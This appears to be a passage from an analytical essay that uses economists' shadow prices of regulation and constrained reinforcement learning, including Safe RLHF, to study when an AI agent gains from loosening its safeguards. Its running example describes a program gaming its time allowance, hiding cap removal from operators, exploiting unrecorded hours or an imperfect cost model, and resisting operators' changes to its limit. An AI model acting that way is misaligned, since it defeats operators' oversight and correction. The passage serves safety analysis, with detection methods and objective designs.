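Suppose the program in the running example, which scores 20x − x² points for x hours, gets 4 hours a night plus one hour for each extra district it creates in the delivery area. The operators chose this rule because more districts usually mean more work. Each needless district makes the plans worse and lowers the score by 6 points. The program does best by adding three districts, which gives it 7 hours and a final score of 73 points instead of 64, the same result as when it could buy hours at 6 points each.

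Here, though, nobody sells the program any hours. It has no access to the file that sets its cap, and its logged running time would never exceed what the rule allowed. Controls designed to detect tampering would therefore miss the behaviour. Like a substitute, the extra districts also reduce the cap's removal value, from 36 points to 27.

Ito and Sallee's method is one way to detect this. If an agent's time allowance jumps when a job reaches 500 files, its operators can check whether an unusual number of jobs contain exactly 500. A cluster there might be a coincidence, but that becomes unlikely if they move the threshold to 600 and the cluster moves to 600 as well.

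Giving the agent the same time allowance for every job would remove its reason to inflate the number of files, but could leave large jobs short of time and small ones with time unused. In the Japanese simulation, the equivalent flat rule was the most expensive of the three. It would be safer to base the allowance on a quantity that predicts the work but the agent can't affect, such as the number of orders customers placed that day.

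Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Regulators generally have to allow a return at least equal to the cost of capital, or investors would withhold their money. Operators don't owe an agent any such return, and they can change the formula for its allowance overnight without a rate case. Carmakers knew the thresholds years in advance and employed engineers to design around them, whereas an agent may have no information about how its allowance is calculated.

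The motives differ too. A company answers to shareholders who want profit, so economists can reasonably assume it will add weight or equipment whenever the gain exceeds the cost. An AI agent's objective might include a penalty for padding its workload, in which case premise 5 would fail for this lever. Finally, the carmakers acted legally. They built heavier cars and met the published targets for those weights, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what an optimizer would do if it could loosen its limit only by deceiving the regulator or disabling the rule.

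## What firms pay to escape rules, and why they often pay little

A Japanese carmaker could look up in the published rules how heavy a car had to be to get an easier target. Few restrictions come with such a formula, so firms often have to invent a way around them, such as a new product or a subsidiary that the rule doesn't cover. If firms respond to shadow prices, they should invent most when their limits cost them most. Economists have tested this prediction on banks. They have also used the price of existing loopholes to measure λ, and have asked why firms spend so little on changing the rules themselves.

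### Shadow prices and new bank products

In 1975 the economist William Silber proposed a theory of constraint-induced innovation. In this theory, a bank faces limits from regulators, its own policies and market conditions such as customers' demand for loans. It looks for new products when an outside change lowers its profits or makes one of these limits more costly to obey.

Ben-Horim and Silber (1977), in *Financial innovation*, tested the second of these triggers with a linear programme. They used it to calculate the shadow prices of deposits and capital for 1952–70 at one major New York bank and at a group of four large ones. They predicted that a shadow price would rise before the banks introduced a product that eased the limit, and fall straight after. According to Vlachakis (1990), in *Financial innovations in a programming framework*, the prices seemed to explain four new products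 satisfactorily. One was the negotiable certificate of deposit of 1961, a deposit receipt that the holder can sell before it matures. An American rule called Regulation Q capped the interest on ordinary time deposits, and the certificates brought back money that depositors had moved elsewhere. The others were a type of long-term debt that counted as capital (1965), and commercial paper and loan repurchase agreements (both 1969).

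Four products in three separate years are few events for a test. Silber (1983) later used a larger sample in *The Process of Financial Innovation*, attributing more than half of 38 new American financial instruments to constraints and most of the rest to changes in law and technology. But he classified them informally and had no shadow prices to check the classification against.

Vlachakis repeated the exercise for 1965–85 with the London clearing banks, the large high-street banks that settled cheques with one another. In his model, a bank's deposits and capital are fixed, and the bank divides the money among cash, bills, government stock, loans and other assets to earn as much interest as possible, subject to limits on liquidity, capital and the demand for loans. Solving the problem for each year gives a series of shadow prices.

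In one version for 1967, another £1 in a current account costs the bank no interest. The bank puts 8p of it in cash, which earns nothing, and 13.5p in government stock at 6.7%. It can't make more loans without breaking its capital limit, so it puts the other 78.5p in Treasury bills at 7.4%. The extra deposit adds 6.7p a year to profit. Another £1 of shareholders' capital adds 26.5p after a 4.4p dividend, because each pound of capital lets the bank hold about £13 of risky assets. The bank lends the new pound at 9.2% and moves £12.07 from Treasury bills into loans, which pay 1.8 percentage points more.

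This calculation requires a number for the capital limit, and British regulators didn't publish one. They judged each bank's capital flexibly, so Vlachakis tried four assumptions. The table shows the value of capital under each assumption around 1975, when the banks introduced floating-rate notes as a new source of capital. The last column counts the statistical tests that supported the theory.

| Assumed limit on risky assets and loans per £1 of capital | Yearly gain from another £1 of share capital, 1974–76 average | Tests that support the theory |
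|---|---|---|
| Large banks' average ratio in the previous year | 34p | 2 of 8 |
| Average ratio for each of three regulatory periods | 24p | 1 of 8 |
| Average ratio for all 21 years | 18p | 4 of 8 |
| Highest ratio at any large bank in the previous year | 8p | 5 of 8 |

The shadow price changes more than fourfold depending on the assumed limit. Under the first assumption, the capital limits restrict lending in most years from 1971. Under the last, they never do, because loan demand or the liquidity rules always restrict it first. Yet the theory scores best under the last assumption. The shadow prices in that version mostly follow interest rates and the gap between what banks earned and what they paid, so that score is poor evidence that pressure from the capital rules led to new products.

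### How much the London test shows

For each type of deposit or capital, and for the balance sheet as a whole, Vlachakis sorted the 21 years by whether the shadow price peaked and whether the banks introduced something new. He then tested whether the two were related, using a chi-squared test at the 10% significance level. In the four versions above, 12 of 32 tests showed a relationship. In five further versions, in four of which the bank was risk-averse, 18 of 25 did.

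These results rely on prices that Vlachakis averaged over three years, including the year after the one in question. A high price just after an innovation could help to create a peak in the year of the innovation, although the theory predicts a fall at that point. He defended the averaging by arguing that managers probably respond to long trends, but conceded that he had not verified this. With the original yearly prices, the counts drop to 9 of 32 and 6 of 25.

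More than half of those 15 successes come from tests of the balance sheet as a whole. Only 7 of the 48 tests of particular types of deposit and capital succeed, and about 5 would be expected to by chance at the 10% level.

The balance-sheet result depends on two dates. Vlachakis assigned the innovations that concern the whole balance sheet to 1975 and 1981, and in several versions the averaged price peaks in 1975 and 1980. The test counts 1980 as a match for 1981. If two peaks fell in random years, and each could match an innovation in the same year or the next, both would match about once in 52 tries. That would be fairly strong evidence if Vlachakis had fixed the dates in advance, but he chose the innovations afterwards, in what he calls "a more or less arbitrary way", and picked the major peaks without a numerical rule. He also added years in which a type of deposit or capital grew by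 more than 60%. Inflation and interest rates were high around both peaks, which would have raised the model's prices and could have prompted new products for other reasons.

The timing of one product suggests a different explanation. A London market in sterling certificates of deposit opened in 1968, but the clearing banks didn't issue them in their own names until 1971. An agreement among the banks on interest rates and other restrictions had kept them out until a Bank of England reform opened the market to them. The banks may well have wanted to issue certificates for years, in which case the date shows when they became able to, rather than when λ was highest.

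In the economist Edward Kane's account, which Vlachakis sets out, banks find a way round a rule, regulators adapt, and banks adapt again. Kane expects banks to react faster than regulators, so a rule is often out of date.

In the 1960s, British clearing banks had to keep fixed shares of their deposits in cash and liquid assets, and they set up subsidiaries that the liquidity rules didn't cover. After the reform of 1971, they competed for large deposits directly, and their lending and the money supply grew rapidly. In December 1973 the Bank of England introduced the "corset", which required a bank to leave money interest-free at the Bank of England if its interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The corset ended in 1980. When regulators pressed for more capital in the 1980s, banks did more off-balance-sheet business that needed no capital.

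Kane's account makes Silber's prediction harder to test. If regulators close a loophole soon after banks find it, the shadow price may fall only briefly, and the fall could be invisible in yearly figures. Kane's account also fits almost any sequence of rules and inventions, so this history illustrates the account but doesn't test it.

### What the use of a loophole reveals

An alternative is to measure λ from what firms pay for a loophole, with no need to model the whole firm. Suppose a carmaker must raise its cars' average fuel economy by 4 miles per gallon. Genuine improvements of a miles per gallon cost C(a) dollars per car. The carmaker can also earn credits worth z miles per gallon through a loophole, at a cost of K(z). It minimizes C(a) + K(z) subject to a + z ≥ 4, and at the best mixture

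C′(a) = K′(z) = λ.

The carmaker can save money by shifting between genuine improvement and the loophole until the last unit of each costs the same. An economist who can observe the marginal cost of loophole credit, K′(z), therefore learns the shadow price, λ, without knowing the carmaker's engineering costs.

Suppose C(a) is 5a² and credits cost $15 per mile per gallon. The carmaker makes genuine improvements until their marginal cost reaches $15, which happens at 1.5 miles per gallon, and gets the other 2.5 from the loophole. Both marginal costs are then $15, so λ is $15.

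The equality holds only if the firm uses the loophole and could use more of it. Suppose the law limits credits to 1 mile per gallon. The carmaker uses them all and makes 3 miles per gallon of genuine improvements, the last of which costs $30 per mile per gallon. The loophole's $15 is then only a lower bound on λ. If a firm ignores an available loophole, the cost of the first credit is an upper bound on λ.

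Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, applied this method to American fuel-economy standards. Some cars could run on either petrol or a fuel made mostly of ethanol, and the rules credited them with far better mileage than they achieved. The parts needed to make a car run on both fuels had a known cost. Anderson and Sallee estimate that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers only $9–27 per vehicle. The fine was $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon below the standard, so the estimate is consistent with carmakers preferring the loophole to the fine.

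The estimate counts only the cost of the parts. If some buyers would pay extra for a car that can use either fuel, the loophole costs the carmaker less and λ is even lower. If engineers had to delay other projects to fit the parts, λ is higher.

### A loophole in bank capital rules

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks found a way to hold less capital against the same risks. A bank set up a conduit, a separate company that bought loans and other assets and paid for them by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. The bank promised to fund the conduit if investors stopped buying new paper. Investors could stop buying before the assets went bad, so the bank often had to repay investors in full and bear the losses.

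The capital rules treated this promise as less risky than owning the assets. According to *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Chen, 2022), the loophole exempted at least 90% of the usual capital charge. If a bank had to hold $8 million of capital against $100 million of assets, moving the assets to a conduit would free at least $7.2 million. If it freed exactly $7.2 million and the conduit cost an extra $36,000 a year, the bank would pay half a cent a year for each dollar of capital freed. If freeing the last dollar also cost this much, λ would be half a cent.

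Kisin and Manela (2016), in *The shadow cost of bank capital requirements*, used the banks' actual choices and costs in this way. They estimate that raising the capital requirement by one percentage point would have cost the participating banks a combined $220 million a year. The summary on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements* (2016), credits Anderson and Sallee with the method. It notes that the method doesn't require estimates of things economists can't observe directly, such as how customers respond to prices.

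Banks used the loophole heavily despite this small estimate. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012), in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, found that commercial banks had set up conduits for assets worth $1.3 trillion. They conclude that the main motive was to avoid capital requirements, and that banks with less capital did more to structure their guarantees for this purpose. This supports Silber's idea better than the London tests do, because it compares banks under the same rules and finds more avoidance where capital was scarcer. However, banks with little capital may have differed in other ways, such as being more willing to take risks.

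Chen's main finding suggests that the loophole had a less visible cost. Investors valued a bank less when its conduit's paper was so short-term that the bank would bear any credit losses. A manager who cared about the share price would count this as part of K′(z), so an estimate of λ that leaves it out would be too low.

### What a small estimate means

A low λ measured from a loophole doesn't show that the rule would cost little if the loophole closed. In the carmaker example, λ is $15 because credits are unlimited. Without them, the carmaker would have to get all 4 miles per gallon from genuine improvements, and λ would be C′(4), or $40. Kisin and Manela similarly say that the private cost they measure reflects both how expensive it is to raise capital and how effective the capital rules are.

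If a loophole is cheap, λ can be small even when firms avoid the rule a great deal. Cutting the price of credits from $15 to $5 would lower λ to $5 and raise the carmaker's use of the loophole from 2.5 to 3.5 miles per gallon. Avoidance and λ should rise together only when the rule becomes stricter and the loophole stays the same.

Multiplying these estimates also won't give the cost of a large change, because λ generally rises as a limit tightens. The $220 million is for tightening by one percentage point from the level at the time. Tightening by ten points could cost much more than ten times as much, particularly if regulators also closed the loophole.

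The estimates are evidence against the claim that firms under these rules would have paid large sums for a slightly looser limit. A cheap loophole was available, so they had no reason to pay more than it cost.

### The small sums that firms spend on politics

A firm can also try to change the rule itself. The economist Gordon Tullock observed in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972) that firms and other groups seem to spend far less on influencing politicians than the resulting favours are worth. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder examined this gap in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 U.S. federal elections, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. Most donations came from individuals. Company committees usually gave candidates much less than the law allowed, so the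 legal limit on donations was slack and can't explain the small totals.

These figures cover election campaigns. Firms spend several times as much on lobbyists, which makes it less puzzling, but still puzzling, that spending is so low while costly rules remain. Cheap influence could explain the low spending, just as a program might give up 1 point for an edit worth 36. It wouldn't explain why the rules remain, because firms would buy more influence until few costly rules were left.

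Free-riding and uncertainty can both lead firms to spend far less on lobbying against a rule than the rule costs them. Suppose a rule costs each of ten firms £10 million, and total lobbying of m million pounds gives a √m/20 chance of repeal, so £1 million buys a 5% chance and £4 million buys 10%. If the firms act together, they stand to gain £100 million, and their best choice is to spend £6.25 million for a 12.5% chance. If each firm acts alone, it considers only its own £10 million, and total spending stops at £62,500, for a 1.25% chance. Uncertainty limits spending to about 6% of the amount at stake even when the firms act together, and free-riding reduces it to a hundredth of that.

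Free-riding can't fully explain why firms often pay little to escape rules. A contract or tax exemption for one company benefits only that company, and industries form trade associations to share the cost of lobbying.

The evidence for uncertainty is more direct. Ansolabehere and his colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In roughly three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work against the donor. If money rarely changes votes, a firm has little reason to spend more. But votes may be a poor measure, because a firm might gain more from a clause a committee adds quietly than from a recorded vote.

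They also conclude that most donors give because they like taking part, just as people join clubs or support causes. On this view, much of the money isn't an attempt to loosen a restriction, so its total is a poor measure of λ.

Legal risk explains why firms avoid bribery, which would often be the most direct way to escape a rule. A manager who pays a bribe may go to prison, while most of the gain goes to the shareholders. But legal risk doesn't explain why firms spend so little on lawful influence.

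### Penalties and the cost of hiding

In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), the economist Arun Malik pointed out that offenders spend money on avoiding detection, and spend more when the fine is larger. The largest possible fine may therefore not be the best one, although earlier work on crime had suggested that a government could deter offences cheaply by checking rarely and fining as heavily as possible.

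Suppose the program in the running example can secretly remove its 4-hour cap and gain 36 points. If the operators find out, they deduct F points. The program can spend h points on hiding the change, which reduces the chance of discovery to 1/(1 + h). Its expected loss is

h + F/(1 + h),

which is smallest when h = √F − 1.

| Penalty F | Points spent on hiding | Chance of discovery | Total expected loss |
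|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 1 in 4 | 7 |
| 64 | 7 | 1 in 8 | 15 |
| 324 | 17 | 1 in 18 | 35 |
| 400 | 19 | 1 in 20 | 39 |

Any penalty above 36 points would make the program leave the cap alone if it couldn't hide what it did. Because it can hide, even a penalty of 324 doesn't deter it, and the operators need one above about 342. Raising the penalty to any level below that doesn't stop the program from breaking the rule and makes it harder to catch.

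The operators could make hiding harder instead. If each point spent on hiding achieved only a quarter as much, any penalty above 100 would deter the program. Better monitoring and larger penalties therefore work well together, whereas a larger penalty alone may mostly lead the program to hide more.

### Which explanations apply to a single AI agent

Free-riding doesn't restrain a program with its own cap, because the program receives all 36 points. It could restrain several programs that share a cap but have separate scores, since each would prefer that another take the risk. Copies that all maximize one joint score wouldn't free-ride, because each would count the gain to all of them.

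A program also faces uncertainty, but perhaps less than a firm does, because a program with a copy of the scheduler could test an edit many times before trying it on the real one. A company can't rehearse a vote in Congress that way.

A penalty deters a program only if it worsens the score the program is built to optimize. A fine on the company that runs the program does not affect a score made up of delivery distances and running costs. Shutting the program down affects the score if later nights are included in it. When a penalty does worsen the score, Malik's argument applies, because the program gains by hiding its violations.

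The routing program's objective includes nothing like the pleasure people get from taking part in politics. Firms also act through employees, who may refuse an illegal order or report it. A single program that plans and carries out the whole change does not depend on people who could refuse or report it, so its operators have to provide that check.

The loophole method might help them do so. Suppose the operators sell the program extra hours at 6 points each, and it regularly buys 3 a night, which implies λ is 6. If the program finds an unmonitored machine that provides equally useful hours for 1 point each, it will buy none from the operators and take 5.5 from the machine. If purchases suddenly dropped while the nightly workload stayed the same, the operators would have a reason to look for a loophole.

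## Shadow prices inside the training of AI systems

An economist has to infer a firm's shadow price from what the firm pays for a loophole. Some developers train AI systems with a method that calculates the shadow price, λ, explicitly and adjusts it in every round of training. This λ is a real shadow price, but it belongs to the designers' optimization problem, and the system being trained cannot move the limit that λ applies to.

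### A limit on average cost

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Researchers usually model the program's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit d on it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the problem as

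maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The program's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the expected total reward under that policy, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. The cost might be wear on a robot's parts or damage to its surroundings.

Because the limit applies to an expected total, a policy can exceed it on some occasions and stay below it on others. Suppose the delivery program can run for only 0, 4 or 8 hours, which score 0, 30 and 96 points, and its operators limit it to an average of 4 hours a night. Running for 4 hours every night scores 30. Tossing a coin each night to choose between 0 and 8 hours also averages 4 hours, but scores 48 on average. Operators who never want a run longer than 4 hours need a separate limit for each night.

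### How training finds λ

The usual method is a primal-dual algorithm, which adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase J − λJ_C, treating λ as fixed.
3. Raise λ if the measured cost exceeds d, and lower it, but never below zero, if the cost is under d.
4. Repeat.

The third step follows the formula

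λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α sets how fast λ moves.

In the running example, the program can run for any number of hours x and scores 20x − x². The cap is 4 hours. Suppose the second step always finds the best run for the current λ, which is (20 − λ)/2 hours. With α = 1 and λ starting at zero, training goes as follows.

| Round | λ | Run (hours) | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +6 |
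| 2 | 6 | 7 | +3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 4.75 | +0.75 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 4.375 | +0.375 |

The multiplier approaches 12 and the run approaches 4 hours, but the program exceeds its cap in every round. Setting α to 3 makes λ move faster and overshoot. λ goes from 0 to 18, then 9, then 13.5, while the run goes from 10 hours to 1, then 5.5, then 3.25.

Stooke and colleagues explain that such swings are inherent in the method, because λ adds up past violations and so responds late. Borrowing from industrial control systems, they made λ also depend on the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. In their tests on simulated robots, this damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations.

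### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the responses they prefer more likely. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

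"Safe RLHF" first wrote the limit so that every response must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the paper limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. One response with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 have an average cost of zero.

They trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. The share of its responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared responses from the original and final models, and their judgments were converted to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The final model rated about 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, so by the standard formula it would be expected to win roughly 89% and 80% of comparisons.

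The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new human labels and the later rounds added prompts on which earlier versions had failed. A more direct test compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.01, 0.5, and 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF. Because the test covered only seven values, a weight between them might have matched Safe RLHF.

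Later work keeps the separate cost signal but changes the limit or the way training enforces it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, and adjusts λ using a moving average of the cost model's scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD (2026) restricts the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of adjusting λ.

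### The multiplier belongs to the training procedure

In every version with an adjustable λ, the multiplier estimates how fast the best attainable reward would rise if the designers raised d. The designers can use that estimate because they choose d, but the policy can't, because d appears only in the third step of the algorithm, which the policy doesn't control.

A high-cost policy raises λ, but the second step treats λ as fixed, so training never rewards a policy for lowering λ in later rounds. This does not settle whether the finished policy itself pursues reward minus λ times cost.

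The multiplier usually doesn't outlast training either. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that each layer improves on the output of the one before. Each layer has a multiplier, which the algorithm updates with every batch of data. When training ends, the algorithm returns the network's weights and discards the multipliers.

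In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot to use little energy while keeping up a required speed. The policy received the required speed as an input, and a second network, the critic, calculated a separate λ for each situation. A robot trained this way can adapt to a lower required speed, but it doesn't choose the requirement.

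*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* is a partial exception to the rule that λ is not deployed with the trained model. Its method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. The deployed system therefore includes the trade-off, but in the procedure that selects the text rather than in the model itself.

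### What a unit of unmeasured cost is worth

The policy can't move d, but the algorithm compares d only with the cost it measures. Suppose the program runs for x hours and m of them appear in the record. At λ = 12, training tries to increase

20x − x² − 12(m − 4).

A 4-hour run scores 64 if the record shows all 4 hours, and 76 if it shows only 3. Each hour missing from the record raises the score by 12 points, the shadow price of the limit, even though the program does no extra work.

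Under a hard cap on recorded hours, a second machine whose hours nobody counts is worth using only if the program gets more done with it. With the penalty, the program earns 12 points for each hour it moves to that machine, even if it gets no more done.

If the error persists, λ adjusts to it. Suppose the record omits 3 hours every night. The 4-hour run is then recorded as 1 hour, so the algorithm lowers λ and the program runs longer. Training settles when the program runs for 7 hours, 4 of them recorded, with λ at 6. The program then scores 91 instead of 64, as if the operators had raised the cap to 7, although d is still 4 and every recorded run is within that limit.

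A stricter limit increases the reward for errors that leave hours unrecorded. With a cap of 1 hour, λ would be 18, so each unrecorded hour would be worth 18 points. If keeping an hour off the record lowered the score by 15 points, doing so would produce a net gain under the 1-hour cap but not under the 4-hour one. When the limit is slack, λ is zero and unrecorded hours bring no reward, but a fixed penalty still rewards them however far the program is below the limit.

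Safe RLHF measures harm with a cost model, which makes mistakes. The cost models from the three rounds correctly classified between about 85% and 96% of test responses as safe or harmful. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so it favours responses whose harm the cost model underrates, and each unit of underrating is worth λ units of reward. This can happen even if the language model has no information that a cost model exists.

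The drop in harmful responses to 2.45% is evidence against large-scale exploitation of the cost model, because people rather than the cost model labelled those responses. It is weaker evidence about harms that the labellers would miss, because the cost model learned from similar labels.

### The argument for limits over fixed penalties

Many developers subtract a fixed multiple of an unwanted quantity from the training objective instead of setting a limit on it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is usually the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable.

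They first point out that there may be no penalty that produces the wanted result. Suppose the program's runs of 0, 4 and 8 hours score 0, 30 and 96, and its operators want 4-hour runs. At any price below 12 points per hour, the 8-hour run is best, and at any price above 12, not running is best, so no price makes the 4-hour run best. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example in which every penalty also leads to one extreme or the other.

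An adjustable λ doesn't automatically solve this problem. In the three-run example, λ would hover around 12 while the program alternated between 8 hours and none. In their smooth example, the plain algorithm also fails to settle, but a damped version similar to Stooke and colleagues' finds the right answer at every limit they tested.

Their second argument is that choosing a penalty takes a lot of trial and error. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties covering six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as the step size α, 15 reached it. The classifier with an explicit limit was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one whose penalty came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works,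 so the experiment mainly measures how much searching a penalty requires. Adjusting λ added about 5% to the training time in this task and under 2% in another.

The third argument concerns accountability. Raising d visibly relaxes a requirement, but a developer can get the same effect by lowering a penalty, which seems to be only tuning. In the running example, cutting the penalty from 12 points per hour to 6 lengthens the run from 4 hours to 7 without anyone changing an explicit cap.

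Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a system may meet a limit in training but break it on new data. An explicit limit also doesn't correct a faulty measure of cost. It makes the promised level public, but an outsider who uses the same faulty measure to check will find that the system meets the limit, even if the true cost exceeds it.

### Limits that training relaxes by design

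Designers often don't know which limits are realistic. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, therefore let the training algorithm relax limits by itself, at a price. Designers choose a function h(u), the cost of relaxing a limit by u. The algorithm relaxes the limit until a little more relaxation would cost as much as it gains:

h′(u) = λ.

Here λ is the shadow price at the relaxed limit. If h(u) = βu²/2, its slope is βu, so u = λ/β. A larger β increases the penalty for relaxing the limit.

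In the running example, relaxing the 4-hour cap by u hours lowers λ to 12 − 2u. Setting βu equal to the new λ gives u = 12/(β + 2).

| β | Relaxation u (hours) | Relaxed cap (hours) | λ at the relaxed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 22 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 11 |

The same condition, h′(u) = λ, determined how many extra hours the program bought from its operators. In resilient learning, the designers deliberately allow the limit to be relaxed and choose the penalty h(u) for relaxing it. The training algorithm, not the policy, controls the relaxation u. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the policy, then raises u if λ exceeds h′(u) and lowers it if not, and finally updates λ by comparing the cost with the relaxed limit.

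If h increases by a constant γ for each unit of relaxation, the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty, as long as the system uses at least as much as the original limit allows. A fixed penalty can therefore be seen as a limit that the system may exceed, with the same penalty for each unit above it.

In resilient learning, unlike in the ordinary algorithm, a policy's behaviour can change its limit. A policy that keeps exceeding its limit raises λ, and a high λ loosens the limit. But each update treats λ and u as fixed, so training doesn't reward a policy for seeking a looser limit.

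Hounie and colleagues tested the method on federated learning, in which many clients, such as separate devices, train one model without pooling their data. The limits required the model's error for each client to stay close to the average. The algorithm relaxed the limits most for clients with many examples from rare classes, where the limits were hardest to meet. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy, once under strict limits and once under relaxed ones, and compared clients of equal rank. In four settings, between 77% and 94% of ranks improved with relaxed limits, by at most 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. A few of the clients that the limits protected lost much more, with the largest losses between 9 and 23 points.

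Relaxation looks better when the requirement was a mistake. In another test, the limits required an image classifier to handle rotated, shifted and resized digits, whether or not the data contained such changes. On data with only shifted digits, the strict limits reduced accuracy from 94.64% to 93.74%, while the relaxed limits raised it to 95.21%.

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the idea to constrained Markov decision processes, searching for a policy and its limits together. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) uses it to limit a forecast's error at each future step. Its algorithm returns the final relaxations along with the trained model, so a developer can check how far each limit has moved.

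### Relaxing the limits with the largest multipliers

Limits on averages allow a system to fail badly in particular cases, so recent work sets a separate limit for every example in the data. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives each example its own multiplier, which measures how much that example's limit affects the best attainable result, divided by how likely the example is to appear. A very large multiplier therefore marks a case that strongly affects the solution but rarely appears in training data.

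Such cases make learning unreliable. Boero and colleagues give the example of choosing a number as close as possible to 1 that doesn't exceed any value of x, where x varies between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, the smallest possible x. If values near 0 are rare, even a large sample may contain none of them, and the answer it gives will be too high.

Their remedy is to cap every multiplier at γ. They prove that the resulting problem corresponds to one in which designers allow any limit to be relaxed for a penalty of γ per unit. Only limits whose multipliers would otherwise exceed γ are relaxed. In the running example, a cap of 8 points per hour would lengthen the run from 4 hours to 6.

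A ceiling on λ that is low enough to take effect relaxes the limit, even though the stated d stays the same. Such a ceiling can look like a routine way to keep training stable. Hounie and colleagues mention an earlier method for federated learning that capped large multipliers as a rule of thumb, and Bohez and colleagues kept their multipliers within a fixed range.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models under limits on individual examples and penalizes relaxing those limits by β times the squared relaxation. Doubling a relaxation therefore quadruples its penalty, and the original limits are restored as β approaches infinity.

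Relaxing the limits with the largest multipliers can be dangerous when those limits are safeguards, because a multiplier measures how much performance would improve if a limit were relaxed slightly, not how much harm the limit prevents. Suppose one limit stops a model from giving dangerous instructions and has a multiplier of 12, while another keeps its answers short and has a multiplier of 2. A shared ceiling of 8 on the multipliers would relax the first limit and leave the second alone. To avoid this, designers would have to give the limit on dangerous instructions a much higher ceiling, or no ceiling.

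## Agents that gain nothing from a looser restriction

Premise 5 of the argument about safeguards is that a system judges changes to a safeguard by the same objective as all its other plans. The delivery program in the running example does this. It scores 20x − x² points for a run of x hours, and it judges edits to its cap by their effect on that score. Designers could instead build an agent that doesn't judge such edits by its score, or one whose objective gives no value to a looser restriction.

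### A limit written into the objective

Suppose a register in the program's settings holds the number 4, and the scheduler stops the program after that many hours. The program loses 1 point for editing the register and 1,000 points for breaking a rule that the designers write into its objective. The rule is "run for no more than 4 hours" in the fixed-limit program and "run for no more hours than the number in the register" in the register program.

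| Program | Leave the register alone and run for 4 hours | Set the register to 10 and run for 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-limit | 64 | −901 |
| Register | 64 | 99 |

The register program gains 35 points from the edit. The fixed-limit program gains nothing, because every run the edit makes possible scores less than the 4-hour run it already has. For this program V′ equals V, so the scheduler's cap is not binding and premise 1 is false. Premise 5 still holds, because the program evaluates the edit by its ordinary objective.

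The fixed-limit program has no incentive to delete its own rule either. It would evaluate the deletion by its present objective, and without the rule it would run for 10 hours, which scores −900 under that objective. Bostrom lists the tendency to keep one's present goals among the dangers of capable agents, but here that tendency protects the rule.

Writing the rule into the objective also protects it from the operators. If they decide that 6 hours would be better, the program has a reason to resist the change, because its present objective scores a 6-hour run at −916. If the objective refers to the register instead, the operators can change their minds, but the program can again gain by changing the register itself.

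A third wording, "run for no more hours than the register would show if the program had not influenced it", avoids both problems. The operators can still raise the limit to 6, but the program gains nothing by raising it itself. This wording is harder to apply because the program has to estimate what the register would have shown without its influence, and the designers have to decide whether an accurate report that persuades a manager to allow more time counts as influence. None of the three wordings stops the program from using the nearest unblocked strategy, such as moving work to a second machine.

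### Deference that no score can buy

A penalty protects a safeguard only while the penalty is larger than the gain from removing the safeguard. For example, a 50-point penalty protects the original program's 4-hour cap but not a 1-hour cap, because removing that cap gains 81 points.

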